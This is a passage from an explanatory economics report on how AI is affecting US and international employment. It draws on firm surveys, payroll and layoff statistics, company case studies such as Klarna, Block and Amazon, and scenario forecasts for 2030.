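The Census survey covers the whole economy, while Ramp's heavy spenders, which grew, are mostly small firms in technology, finance and professional services. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict. A young software company may use AI to build more products, while an established insurer may use it to process the same number of claims with fewer people.

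Executives in other countries give similar answers. In NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. That would be about 1.1 million jobs if it applied to all 159 million US jobs. Employees, whom Yotzov and colleagues also surveyed, expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%. Executives know more about their firms' hiring plans, but they are not necessarily better at predicting how customers and competitors will respond to AI. The average is also a poor guide to any single firm. For a firm with 50 staff, 0.7% is less than one job, so a few firms would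 have to make much larger cuts.

Executives expect AI to cut mostly office support jobs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives, who expected a small overall decline in employment in the near term. Larger companies were more inclined to cut routine clerical jobs, and smaller ones to add technical jobs. Even if the cuts and additions balanced out, few dismissed clerks would be able to take the new technical jobs.

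### Why adopters may mislead

In a 2026 paper cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Chandar and Klein Teeselink describe four problems with comparing firms that adopt AI to firms that don't: firms choose whether to adopt, researchers measure adoption poorly, firms react to AI before they use it, and adopters affect other firms.

Firms that choose AI are often already doing well. In Ramp's data, the typical adopter had grown by 6.0% in the year before adoption, compared with 1.6% for firms that never adopted. Adopters were also far more likely to have venture capital backing. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that US public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, tend to be larger and more valuable and to spend more on research. Among firms whose work AI could help with, those with more technical skill and managerial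 capacity are more likely to adopt it, according to *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026). These strengths would also help a firm grow without AI.

This problem is smaller in Denmark, where firms' size, age, productivity and other recorded characteristics explain only 1.3% of the differences in whether employers of workers in the same occupation encourage them to use chatbots. Employers that encourage chatbot use therefore look much like those that don't, though they could still differ in unrecorded ways.

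Studies also define adoption differently. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* warns that different measures can lead to different conclusions. Ramp's records miss free chatbots, for example, so some firms counted as non-adopters have staff who use AI every day. The Danish survey captures that use but treats an employer that merely approves of chatbots much like one that has reorganized its work around them. Both errors tend to make adopters and non-adopters look more alike than they are.

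Firms that don't use AI yet may stop hiring because they expect it to do the work soon. Comparing them with firms that do use it would then show no difference, even though the expectation of AI had caused job losses. AI could therefore have contributed to the fall in entry-level employment despite the Danish findings, but this is hard to test without knowing why managers decided not to hire.

Adopters can also grow by taking business from other firms. Suppose two firms each employ 100 people and sell 500 units a year. One adopts AI, which raises its yearly output per worker from five units to six. It then lowers its price and takes 160 units of sales from its competitor.

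| | Sales before | Staff before | Sales after | Staff after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 500 | 100 | 660 | 110 |
| Competitor | 500 | 100 | 340 | 68 |
| Both firms | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 178 |

The adopter has 10% more staff, but the two firms together have 11% fewer. If the lower price brought in enough new customers for the competitor to still sell 450 units, the competitor would keep 90 staff and no jobs would be lost overall. For that to happen, total sales would have to rise by 11%.

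Brynjolfsson raised this objection to the Ramp study, according to Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026). Comparing early adopters with later ones doesn't solve the problem, because the later adopters may be the competitors that lose business. In Gulf Times' *What AI means for growth and jobs*, the economists who conducted another study of adopters argue that the main risk to workers is losing their jobs to workers at other firms that use AI. They conclude that a country that slows adoption could lose jobs to foreign competitors. That argument is strongest for industries that trade internationally and much weaker for local accountants or hospitals.

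Humlum and Vestergaard argue that firms adopting AI in Denmark have taken few jobs from other firms, because the adopters' own employment hasn't changed. The 11 occupations they study have also kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in the economy. Neither point rules out such an effect in the Ramp study, where the firms that spent heavily on AI did grow.

An experiment could avoid the problem that firms choose whether to adopt AI. *Mapping AI into Production* ran such an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, giving some of them information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI. Tracking their hiring would show how AI affects employment inside a firm, but would miss jobs lost at competitors outside the experiment.

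The effect on jobs also depends on how long ago a firm adopted AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier generation of industrial AI in US manufacturing, using data for 2017 and 2021. Adopters at first became less productive and shed workers, but those that survived this period later grew faster. Data collected too soon after adoption might therefore show only the cuts, and data limited to surviving firms would show only the growth.

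### If AI helps beginners most, why hire fewer of them?

One of the earliest studies of generative AI at work found that it helped novices more than the most skilled staff, which makes the fall in entry-level hiring look odd. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed customer support staff at a large call centre that gradually introduced an AI assistant. On average, staff resolved 15% more problems per hour, according to SIEPR. Novices and less-skilled staff resolved 30% more, while the most skilled got no faster and the quality of their responses fell slightly.

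If a novice who earns $20 an hour goes from resolving 2 problems an hour to 2.6, the cost per problem falls from $10 to $7.69, while the cost per problem for the most skilled staff stays the same.

Part of the explanation may be that employers adjust by hiring less, regardless of which workers AI helps most. If AI helps each of a call centre's 100 staff resolve 15% more problems, the centre needs only 87 people to resolve the same number. If 30 people leave each year, it can reach 87 by hiring 17 replacements instead of 30. New applicants then have 43% fewer openings, even though AI would have helped them more than the people who stayed. But reduced hiring doesn't fully explain the payroll data, because experienced people also apply for jobs, and their employment in exposed occupations has held up.

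Employers may prefer experience because using AI well takes judgment. Unlike call centre staff, who don't choose their problems, many office workers have to decide what to ask AI and whether to trust the answer. In *Who Uses AI (and How)*, Imas describes an experiment that gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya access to an AI adviser and let them choose their own questions. The average effect was zero, but revenue rose by more than 15% among owners who had been doing well and fell by about 8% among those who had been doing badly.

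The reason for the split is less clear. Imas says the weaker owners asked about harder, more open-ended problems, on which the AI's advice was less practical. SIEPR says they were more likely to act on generic advice that didn't suit their business. In either case, AI widened the gap between strong and weak performers. Unlike business owners, junior office workers usually have their tasks set by a manager, so the Kenyan result may apply more to experienced professionals than to trainees.

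Hosseini and Lichtinger's explanation is that AI also takes over the simple tasks juniors used to do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a related argument by David Autor and Neil Thompson that when the tasks needing little expertise are automated, the occupation becomes more skilled, with fewer jobs and higher pay. Automating the expert tasks tends to lower pay, since more people can do the remaining work. An AI assistant in a call centre helps beginners by supplying expertise, while software that writes routine code replaces some of their work. The overall effect will therefore differ between occupations.

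The case of the Danish workers who moved into IT support suggests that AI can help newcomers too. But unlike new graduates, they already had jobs and work experience.

### From chatbots to agents

Most of this evidence is about chatbots, and agents could have a larger effect on employment because they need less supervision. The Danish records end in December 2024, and the executives who reported little effect on jobs answered no later than January 2026.

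The Ramp study gives an early indication of what happens at firms that use agents, because firms with high AI spending per employee tend to buy coding agents and direct access to models, not just chat subscriptions. Engineering staff at these firms grew by 7.3%, and entry-level engineering staff by 6.3%, which suggests that coding agents were not yet replacing programmers on a large scale. Both figures are below the 10.2% growth in the firms' total employment, but the fall in engineers' share of staff was not statistically significant. Since these firms were probably expanding anyway, agents might still have reduced the number of engineers they needed for each product.

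Startups built around AI seem to need fewer people. *AI-Native Firms* looked at startups from Y Combinator's startup programme and others funded by venture capital, and compared AI-native firms with others in the same industry that started at about the same time. The AI-native firms had 25% fewer staff but similar valuations, and the entry-level share of their staff was about 15% lower. Together, these figures imply about 36% fewer entry-level jobs per firm (0.75 × 0.85 = 0.64). This doesn't necessarily contradict the hiring at Ramp's heavy spenders, since a firm can have few staff for its value and still be growing fast. There may also be more startups if AI makes them cheaper to start.

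## How many layoffs does AI explain?

US employers named AI as a reason for about 121,000 job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, roughly 0.7% of the country's layoffs in that period. The figure relies on employers' own explanations, and they have reasons both to exaggerate AI's role and to hide it. It also leaves out most of the jobs that firms stop filling, where the evidence of displacement is strongest.

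### How Challenger counts job cuts

The 121,000 figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month it collects announcements of job cuts and sorts them by industry, state and the reason the employer gives. Its *Challenger Report October 2025* covers nearly 450 job-cut plans from a single month. The firm added AI to its list of reasons in 2023.

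An announced job cut may not lead to a layoff. The exchange operator CME Group says employers may be removing vacant posts or withdrawing plans to hire, and the cuts may come much later or never. Some announced cuts are offers of early retirement, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Job Cut Report November 2025* (2025).

Challenger also seems to assign each round of cuts a single reason, since the totals for different reasons add up without overlap. If a firm cuts 1,000 jobs, 700 because sales have fallen and 300 because software now does the work, Challenger would attribute either all 1,000 to AI or none.

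Employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Much of the drop is because the 2025 total included mass dismissals of US federal workers. Government cuts fell 92%, while cuts outside government fell about 23%.

By contrast, cuts attributed to AI this year had reached 142,393 by the end of November, up 160% on a year earlier, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). This year's cuts make up two-thirds of the 214,218 attributed to AI since 2023.

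| 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| August and September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The April and May figures come from two CME Group sources (both 2026). The August and September figures are the yearly totals minus the figures for the other months.

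Monthly totals of AI-attributed cuts jump because a few large announcements dominate them. The more than sixteenfold rise between October and November can't reflect an equal rise in AI's ability to replace workers. The totals also swung in 2025, when October accounted for 31,039 of the year's 54,836 AI-attributed cuts and December for 142, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2025 Year-End Challenger Report*. A single month's figure is therefore weak evidence of the trend, though the rise from 2025 to 2026 is large enough to take seriously.

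### What share of all layoffs is that?

The government's Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) counts layoffs that have happened, using a sample of about 21,000 workplaces. In 2026, monthly layoffs were 1.66 million in January (Bureau of Labor Statistics), peaked at 1.88 million in March (Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026)), and were 1.57 million in October (Carter (2026), in *Job Market*). The ten-month total was about 17.15 million. Challenger counted 121,401 AI-attributed cuts over the same months, calculated by subtracting November's figure from its total through November.

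121,401 ÷ 17,150,000 = 0.7%

Challenger recorded 617,189 job cuts for all reasons in those months, equal to 3.6% of layoffs. The 21% of job cuts that headlines attribute to AI is therefore a share of a small and unusual part of the total, made up mostly of cuts that large employers announced publicly.

The two sources measure slightly different things. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) also counts people fired for misconduct or poor work and seasonal workers whose jobs have ended. If only a third of the layoffs it counts were permanent cuts of the kind Challenger tracks, AI's share would be about 2%. But some of the 121,401 cuts have not happened yet, and some never will.

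The share of layoffs attributed to AI is rising from a very low base. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 21.2 million layoffs in 2025 (*Layoffs and Discharges*, 2026), so AI-attributed cuts were about 0.26% of the total.

AI could account for a small share of layoffs nationally but a large share in one industry. Until November, technology companies made most of the announcements that mentioned AI. The information sector laid off about 356,000 people from January to July. If every cut attributed to AI through July had been in that sector, AI would account for 32% of its layoffs. The true figure must be lower, because many technology workers are counted in other sectors in the official statistics. Layoffs in the information sector were unusually high in the spring, at 2% of the workforce in both April and June, about double the national rate. By July the rate was back to 1.4%, the same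 as a year earlier.

There is no sign of a broader wave of layoffs. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that employers laid off 1% of all workers in October, close to the lowest rate on record. He also reports that job openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and 108,000 in professional and business services. These are among the industries that AI seems most likely to affect.

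### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is one of the clearest cases of AI taking over work people used to do. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the total. Klarna said this equaled the work of 700 full-time agents.

Most of those agents worked for outsourcing companies, so they would not have shown up as Klarna layoffs. Klarna's own workforce shrank mainly because it stopped hiring. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that about a fifth of technology workers leave their employer in a normal year. At that rate, a firm that replaces nobody shrinks by 36% in two years.

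Klarna also had financial reasons to shrink. Its valuation fell from $45.6 billion in 2021 to $6.7 billion in 2022, and it laid off about a tenth of its staff in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to present itself as a leader in AI.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but its AI assistant kept handling most conversations. Klarna had overestimated how much of the job AI could do well, but much of the displacement was real.

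### Block and Amazon

In February 2026 Block, the company behind the payment services Square and Cash App, announced it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, reducing its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said the business was doing well and that AI tools let smaller teams do more. Block's engineers had been using Goose, the company's own AI agent, for more than a year.

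Over-hiring is the obvious alternative explanation. Block had about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019 and more than 12,000 three years later, and even after the cuts it was more than 50% larger than before the pandemic. Dorsey accepted that the company had over-hired. When Block cut 931 jobs in March 2025, he told staff that the aim was not to replace them with AI. AI agents improved a great deal over the following year, so he may have been right both times. But it is hard to believe that agents made 40% of the company's staff unnecessary in eleven months if all those people had been fully occupied before.

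Amazon's statements were less consistent. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff he expected AI to reduce the number of corporate employees over the next few years. The company cut 14,000 corporate jobs that October and mentioned AI in its message to staff. Two days later Jassy told investors that AI was not really the reason, at least not yet, and that he wanted fewer layers of management. Amazon cut another 16,000 jobs in January 2026. It also said it would keep hiring in areas it considered important.

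Counting Amazon's 14,000 job cuts as AI layoffs makes a large difference to the statistics. They would be 45% of the cuts Challenger attributed to AI in October 2025 and a quarter of its AI total for the year.

Amazon illustrates another way AI might lead to job losses. CME Group reports that Andy Challenger, the chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, argued in April that even if AI isn't replacing individual jobs, the money for them is going to AI. A company that dismisses people to pay for data centres has cut jobs because of AI, but this isn't displacement in the usual sense because no machine is doing their work.

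This explanation doesn't fit the largest technology companies very well. Amazon planned to invest about $200 billion in 2026, much of it in AI. If each of the 30,000 jobs it cut had cost $200,000 a year, the cuts would save $6 billion a year, or 3% of the planned investment. Savings on this scale might still matter to investors worried about spending, and they would matter more to a smaller company.

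### Procter & Gamble and Allstate

Much of the November total came from Procter & Gamble, the household-goods maker. It said it would cut its product-supply workforce, the people who make and move its goods, by 20% to 30% by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. Blumenfeld reports 16,807 cuts in consumer products that month, the most since at least 2012, and 15,790 in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If nearly all of the Ohio cuts were Procter & Gamble's, its four-year plan accounted for up to three-quarters of the cuts attributed to AI in November.

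Procter & Gamble might not have to lay off many people to reach its target. If it replaced nobody, it would need between 5.4% and 8.5% of these workers to leave each year. In US manufacturing, about 1.4% of workers resign every month, or roughly 16% a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Procter & Gamble's workers probably resign less often, but ordinary departures could still account for much of the reduction. Local people looking for factory work would then bear most of the loss.

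AI is also only part of what would replace these workers. The phrase "automation and AI" covers the robots and automatic packing lines that factories and warehouses have used for decades, as well as newer systems that plan deliveries or inspect products by camera. The company was also already cutting costs. It had announced in June 2025 that it would cut up to 7,000 office jobs within two years.

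The other large company to cite AI as a factor in job cuts in November was Allstate, an insurer based near Chicago. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, describes the cuts as part of a programme to use AI to become more efficient. By early 2025 Allstate was using OpenAI's models to draft nearly all its messages to people making claims, with staff checking them. As in call centres, lower costs won't bring in more work, because the number of accidents doesn't depend on how much claims cost to process.

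Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, the most that Challenger has recorded for them in any month and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Finance and insurance as a whole laid off between 14,000 and 40,000 people a month from January to July, so the insurers' planned cuts are large enough to show up in official statistics if they make them quickly. It is too early to know whether either company will have to rehire.

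### Are companies blaming AI for other cuts?

Critics call it AI-washing when a company blames AI for cuts it made for other reasons. Executives have a motive to do this, because blaming falling sales or past over-hiring means admitting to a problem, while crediting AI makes them appear to be ahead of competitors. Block's share price jumped after its announcement. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, although his company benefits from the belief that AI can do people's jobs.

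A company that has really automated some work should be able to name the work. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, says in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that many AI projects begin by asking what the company could automate, without identifying a problem to solve. The article concludes that a plan that doesn't specify which work will be redesigned looks much like ordinary cost cutting. Klarna passes this test because it published how many conversations its AI assistant handled. Block's explanation was much vaguer. The test isn't conclusive, since a company could describe its use of AI in detail and still have cut the jobs for some other reason.

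Companies also have reasons not to name AI as the cause of layoffs. Saying that software has replaced people can anger customers, unions and politicians, and the remaining staff may refuse to help automate their own work. Describing the layoffs as "restructuring" is safer. Challenger attributed 133,611 job cuts to restructuring in 2025, more than twice as many as to AI, and some of those restructuring cuts may well have involved AI.

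For AI to explain even 5% of US layoffs from January to October, employers would need to have hidden about six AI layoffs for every one they admitted to. That would bring the total number of AI layoffs to about 857,000, more than all the job cuts Challenger recorded in those months for any reason. Most of the hidden layoffs would therefore have to be at companies that made no public announcement. That is possible, since most layoffs never make the news, but small firms use AI less than large ones.

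Exaggerating AI's role in layoffs (AI-washing) and concealing it could both be common, but among different kinds of employers. A technology company that wants to impress investors has more reason to exaggerate than a hospital or a bank with a unionised workforce. Insurers and manufacturers have also started attributing layoffs to AI, which might mean that AI is now replacing work there, or that the explanation has become more acceptable.

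### What do layoff notices show?

Employers give a very different account when they have to answer on an official form. US federal law generally requires companies with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff, but not to say whether AI was involved. In March 2025 New York became the first state to add a question about this. Employers there have to say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and, if so, whether the technology was AI, robots or something else.

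By early 2026 no employer, including Amazon, had answered yes. Over much the same period, Challenger attributed tens of thousands of job cuts nationwide to AI. Both sources rely on employers' own accounts, but Challenger draws on what employers tell the public and investors, while the yes-or-no answers reflect what they are willing to sign.

This partly supports the AI-washing argument, since a company that tells investors about AI and then leaves the box empty may not believe its own story. But a lawyer would probably advise leaving it empty in any doubtful case, because a yes could attract attention from reporters and politicians and wouldn't benefit the company. Managers could also reasonably answer no if AI had let a team do more work without taking over any particular person's job. No company answered yes in about a year, which suggests that the question is a poor measure, whatever the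 true number is.

Notices also miss many layoffs. Federal law usually requires a notice only when at least 50 people lose their jobs at one site, so a company that dismisses 20 people at each of ten offices may not have to file one. Notices don't cover freelancers, outsourced call-centre staff or jobs left unfilled either.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced in November 2025, would address some of these gaps. As introduced, it would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many positions they had left unfilled, because of AI. The number of unfilled positions matters most, because the fall in young people's employment comes mainly from reduced hiring.

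The bill still lets employers decide whether AI was the cause, a weakness it shares with Challenger's count and New York's form. Asking employers for facts might work better, such as which tasks the dismissed workers did, whether an AI system now does those tasks, and whether the amount of work has changed. If a company processes as many insurance claims as before with 200 fewer people and a new AI system, the reason it gives for the cuts matters much less.

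Unemployment insurance claims record who lost a job and what work they did, whatever reason the employer gave, so they can capture layoffs caused by AI even if the employer never mentioned it. Hyman and colleagues found that claims rose among college graduates in California whose work was exposed to AI. This is suggestive evidence of such layoffs, though the correction after the pandemic hiring boom could also explain the rise.

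## Could job losses become much larger and faster?

US unemployment could pass 10% by 2030, but that would probably require AI's share of the country's work to more than double every year while the workers it replaced struggled to find other jobs. Unemployment is now 4%, and the clearest losses so far are among young people starting their careers. Forecasts of far larger losses depend on what AI may soon be able to do, so today's employment figures can't show that they are wrong.

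### What Dario Amodei predicted

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). This had not happened by May 2026, the earliest date in his forecast, but it could still happen by May 2030, the latest.

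Losing half of entry-level jobs would not be enough to raise unemployment to the forecast 10% to 20%. In ADP's payroll records, 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations hold about 4% of all jobs. If half of those jobs disappeared nationwide and everyone affected kept looking for work, about 3.4 million more people would be unemployed, raising the rate by 2 points. In a labour force of 170 million, 10% unemployment would mean about 10 million more unemployed people than now, and 20% about 27 million more. Many entry-level workers are older than 25, but reaching 10% would still take heavy losses among experienced staff, whose employment has held up so far.

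Amodei thought the economy could grow by 10% a year while a fifth of people had no job. In an ordinary recession, by contrast, people lose jobs because output falls.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that Amodei has since changed his emphasis more than once. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI a general substitute for human labour and warned of a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay. In May he was more optimistic, arguing that if AI did 90% of a job, people would do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he said that large and lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology.

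### Why losses could accelerate

The argument for much larger losses starts with how fast AI agents are improving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that agents can complete half the time, based on how long a person would need for them. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour by early 2025. Another 20 months at that pace would take it to about seven hours, and agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

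Unlike the power loom, which could only weave, AI also affects many occupations at once. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, an Anthropic paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), puts 62% of US workers in "cognitive" occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office work. Even with assistive use counted at half, tasks for which people made significant use of Claude took up about 22% of working time in these occupations by late 2025, compared with 1% in all others.

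Software is cheap to copy. A manufacturer has to buy each additional robot, but once an AI agent can process invoices for one company, its developer can offer it to every company that handles invoices. Each copy needs computing power but no further training.

Competition could then make companies adopt AI suddenly. If one insurer uses AI to halve the cost of handling claims, its rivals have to do the same or lose customers. Amodei expects employers to stop creating jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace the staff they have. The fall in entry-level hiring looks like the first two steps, though remote work and interest rates could explain much of it.

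*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) models a labour market in which AI systems compete with people for jobs, and suggests why layoffs might come later. When AI costs nearly as much as a person in the model, all the displacement comes from reduced hiring. When AI is much cheaper, layoffs account for 59% of the displacement. Few layoffs today would therefore be weak evidence against many layoffs later. However, cheaper AI also reduces total displacement in the model, because firms with lower costs expand and need more people.

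The last step is that displaced workers might find few other jobs. People who lost work to earlier machines moved to jobs that machines couldn't do. If AI can do those jobs too, new demand for work won't necessarily lead employers to hire more people. This step matters most for unemployment, because even very large losses in some occupations do little lasting harm to total employment if other occupations grow fast enough.

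### What could slow them down

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in July 2026 that AI had not materially raised unemployment, and he didn't expect it to within a year. Newer data matched his March finding on workers exposed to AI. He attributes this to AI's uneven abilities. Claude doesn't cover all the tasks of any occupation in the O\*NET database, and complex work still needs people to direct the AI and catch its mistakes.

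Lichtenberg presents this as a rebuttal of Amodei, but McCrory was describing the present and the following year, while Amodei's forecast runs to 2030. Two months later, McCrory co-wrote the Anthropic scenarios, one of which has unemployment near 12% by 2030.

Tasks that AI can't do also delay the rest of the work. An architect whose software draws plans in an hour still has to visit the site and wait for a permit. Korinek and colleagues include this in their model by assuming that one task mostly can't replace another. If AI made half of all tasks 75% cheaper, those tasks' share of spending would fall from a half to a third, and the other two-thirds would go to tasks that people still do.

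This protects human work in general better than it protects the staff of any one firm. In Amodei's example of a tenfold rise in productivity, everyone keeps their job only if customers buy ten times as much. In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, extra unemployment ranges from almost none to 7.2 percentage points, depending on how strongly customers respond to lower prices.

Organisations also change slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. They gained much more once they rebuilt their floors around many small motors, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that companies will go through a similar redesign before AI can do most of their work, and that many people will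 end up supervising AI.

Workers have taken up chatbots much faster than factories took up electricity, but they still use AI for little of their work. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with about 14% of the economy's tasks, and that people used it about a tenth of the time when those tasks came up. AI was therefore involved in only about 1.4% of work. From such a low level, its use could grow very fast, or wider use could be long delayed.

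The law slows the adoption of AI in some professions. A doctor has to sign a prescription, a licensed auditor has to sign an audit, and a company that relies on AI is still liable for the AI's errors. But these rules protect the jobs of the people who sign more than the jobs of those who prepare the work. If AI drafts an audit, a partner can sign it without needing a team of juniors to prepare it.

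Computing power is another limit. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities argues that replacing office workers on a large scale would take vastly more computing power than office work uses now, which would raise its price. Employers would stop replacing workers once AI cost more than the workers did. This limit is real at any given time, but it weakens as developers find ways to do the same task with less computing.

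Past forecasts of mass job loss have also done badly. Anthropic cites a well-known estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had grown healthily. This is a good reason to distrust exposure scores as predictions of job loss. But AI might improve at every kind of office work within a few years, which companies abroad couldn't do.

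### What happened to telephone operators?

Telephone operators are a useful test case for what fast automation does to workers. In the early twentieth century, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the US network, so callers could dial each other directly.

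In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compared young women in cities that had just automated their telephone exchanges with those in cities that hadn't yet. After a city automated, the number of young women working as operators fell by roughly 50% to 80%. Yet later groups of young women were about as likely to have a job as earlier groups. More of them became secretaries and typists, or worked in restaurants.

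Although total employment recovered, the existing operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross followed these women through census records and found that, a decade later, they were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work than operators in cities that had not automated.

So far AI seems to have made it harder for newcomers to find jobs, while experienced workers have mostly kept theirs. That could change if employers move from hiring less to laying people off.

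The young women who came after the telephone operators also had an advantage that today's graduates may lack. Operators held only about 2% of young women's jobs, and other office work was growing quickly, whereas AI affects that other office work too. But automation can be sudden for the people in one city and still take decades to spread across a country. AT&T controlled most of the network and had working machines, yet it didn't replace its last manual exchange until 1978.

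### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues turn these disagreements into three scenarios for the US economy, without assigning probabilities to them. Each scenario depends mainly on how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it, how often it works without a person, and how many new tasks it creates. In the scenarios, office workers who lose their jobs have to look for other work, which takes time. The yearly growth figures in the table are calculated from the estimate of 1.4% for mid-2026.

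| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Yearly growth in that share | 1.35 times | 1.85 times | 2.4 times |
| Portion of AI's work that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Total output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive jobs since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
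| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range. In that scenario, at today's employment levels, about 21 million cognitive jobs would disappear and about 14 million more people would be unemployed. The assumption that AI creates no new tasks for people has little precedent. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 and were about half as numerous from 1987 to 2017. They also assume that displaced office workers would be about a quarter as effective as usual at finding other kinds of work, partly because so many would be looking at once.

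The unemployment figure depends heavily on how quickly pay adjusts. If pay in cognitive occupations fell at once far enough for employers to keep everyone, total unemployment in the extreme scenario would be only 3.1%, but pay in those occupations would be 42% lower than without AI. If pay hardly adjusted, unemployment would reach 15.2%. AI could therefore have done workers substantial harm by 2030 even if unemployment were low.

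Electricians, care workers and others outside cognitive work do well in all three scenarios. In the extreme scenario, their pay is 34% higher than it would be without AI, because the economy is much richer and AI can't do their jobs. The model leaves out robotics, which would undermine this result if it progressed quickly. It also leaves out policy responses and the possibility that job losses reduce spending.

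Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that economists who read an early draft disagreed about which scenario was least realistic. Some saw the extreme one as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. McCrory told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the scenarios are not predetermined and are partly meant to help people plan.

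The public's expectations fall in the middle of the scenarios. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do and how people will use it, then ran each complete set of answers through the model. The median result for 2030 was 4.6% unemployment, close to the substantial scenario, but about a tenth of respondents gave answers in line with the extreme one.

All three scenarios start from the same point and barely diverge before 2028, so the share of work done with AI is a better early sign than unemployment. If that share is still below 3% at the end of 2027, the extreme scenario will be very hard to reach by 2030.

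### Estimates for the next decade

McKinsey expects more movement between jobs than loss of jobs. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) projects that automation will reduce US demand for labour by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs over the next decade, while growth elsewhere will add more than 40 million. Much of the change would happen within occupations, but about 11 million workers, or 7% of employees, might have to change occupation. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast employers automate and how this affects demand for labour.

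Spread evenly over ten years, 11 million people is 1.1 million a year, far fewer than the 21 million layoffs in the United States in 2025. But changing occupation is much harder than changing employer. Ramírez and colleagues find that only about one in seven of these workers could move with little or no retraining. Almost half would face large gaps in skills, face lower pay or need new qualifications, and about 85% of the growing jobs require some kind of credential.

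McKinsey and Amodei also disagree about who is most at risk. More than 70% of the decline in employment that McKinsey estimates is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, mainly in office support, retail and transport, whereas Amodei was thinking of junior lawyers, consultants and programmers. They differ partly because McKinsey includes other kinds of automation, such as machines in warehouses.

Economists as a group are less alarmed than Amodei, but they disagree. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Eight expected no net change, five expected a net loss and three a net gain. The sample is tiny, and the net change in jobs is a poor guide to how many workers would have to change jobs.

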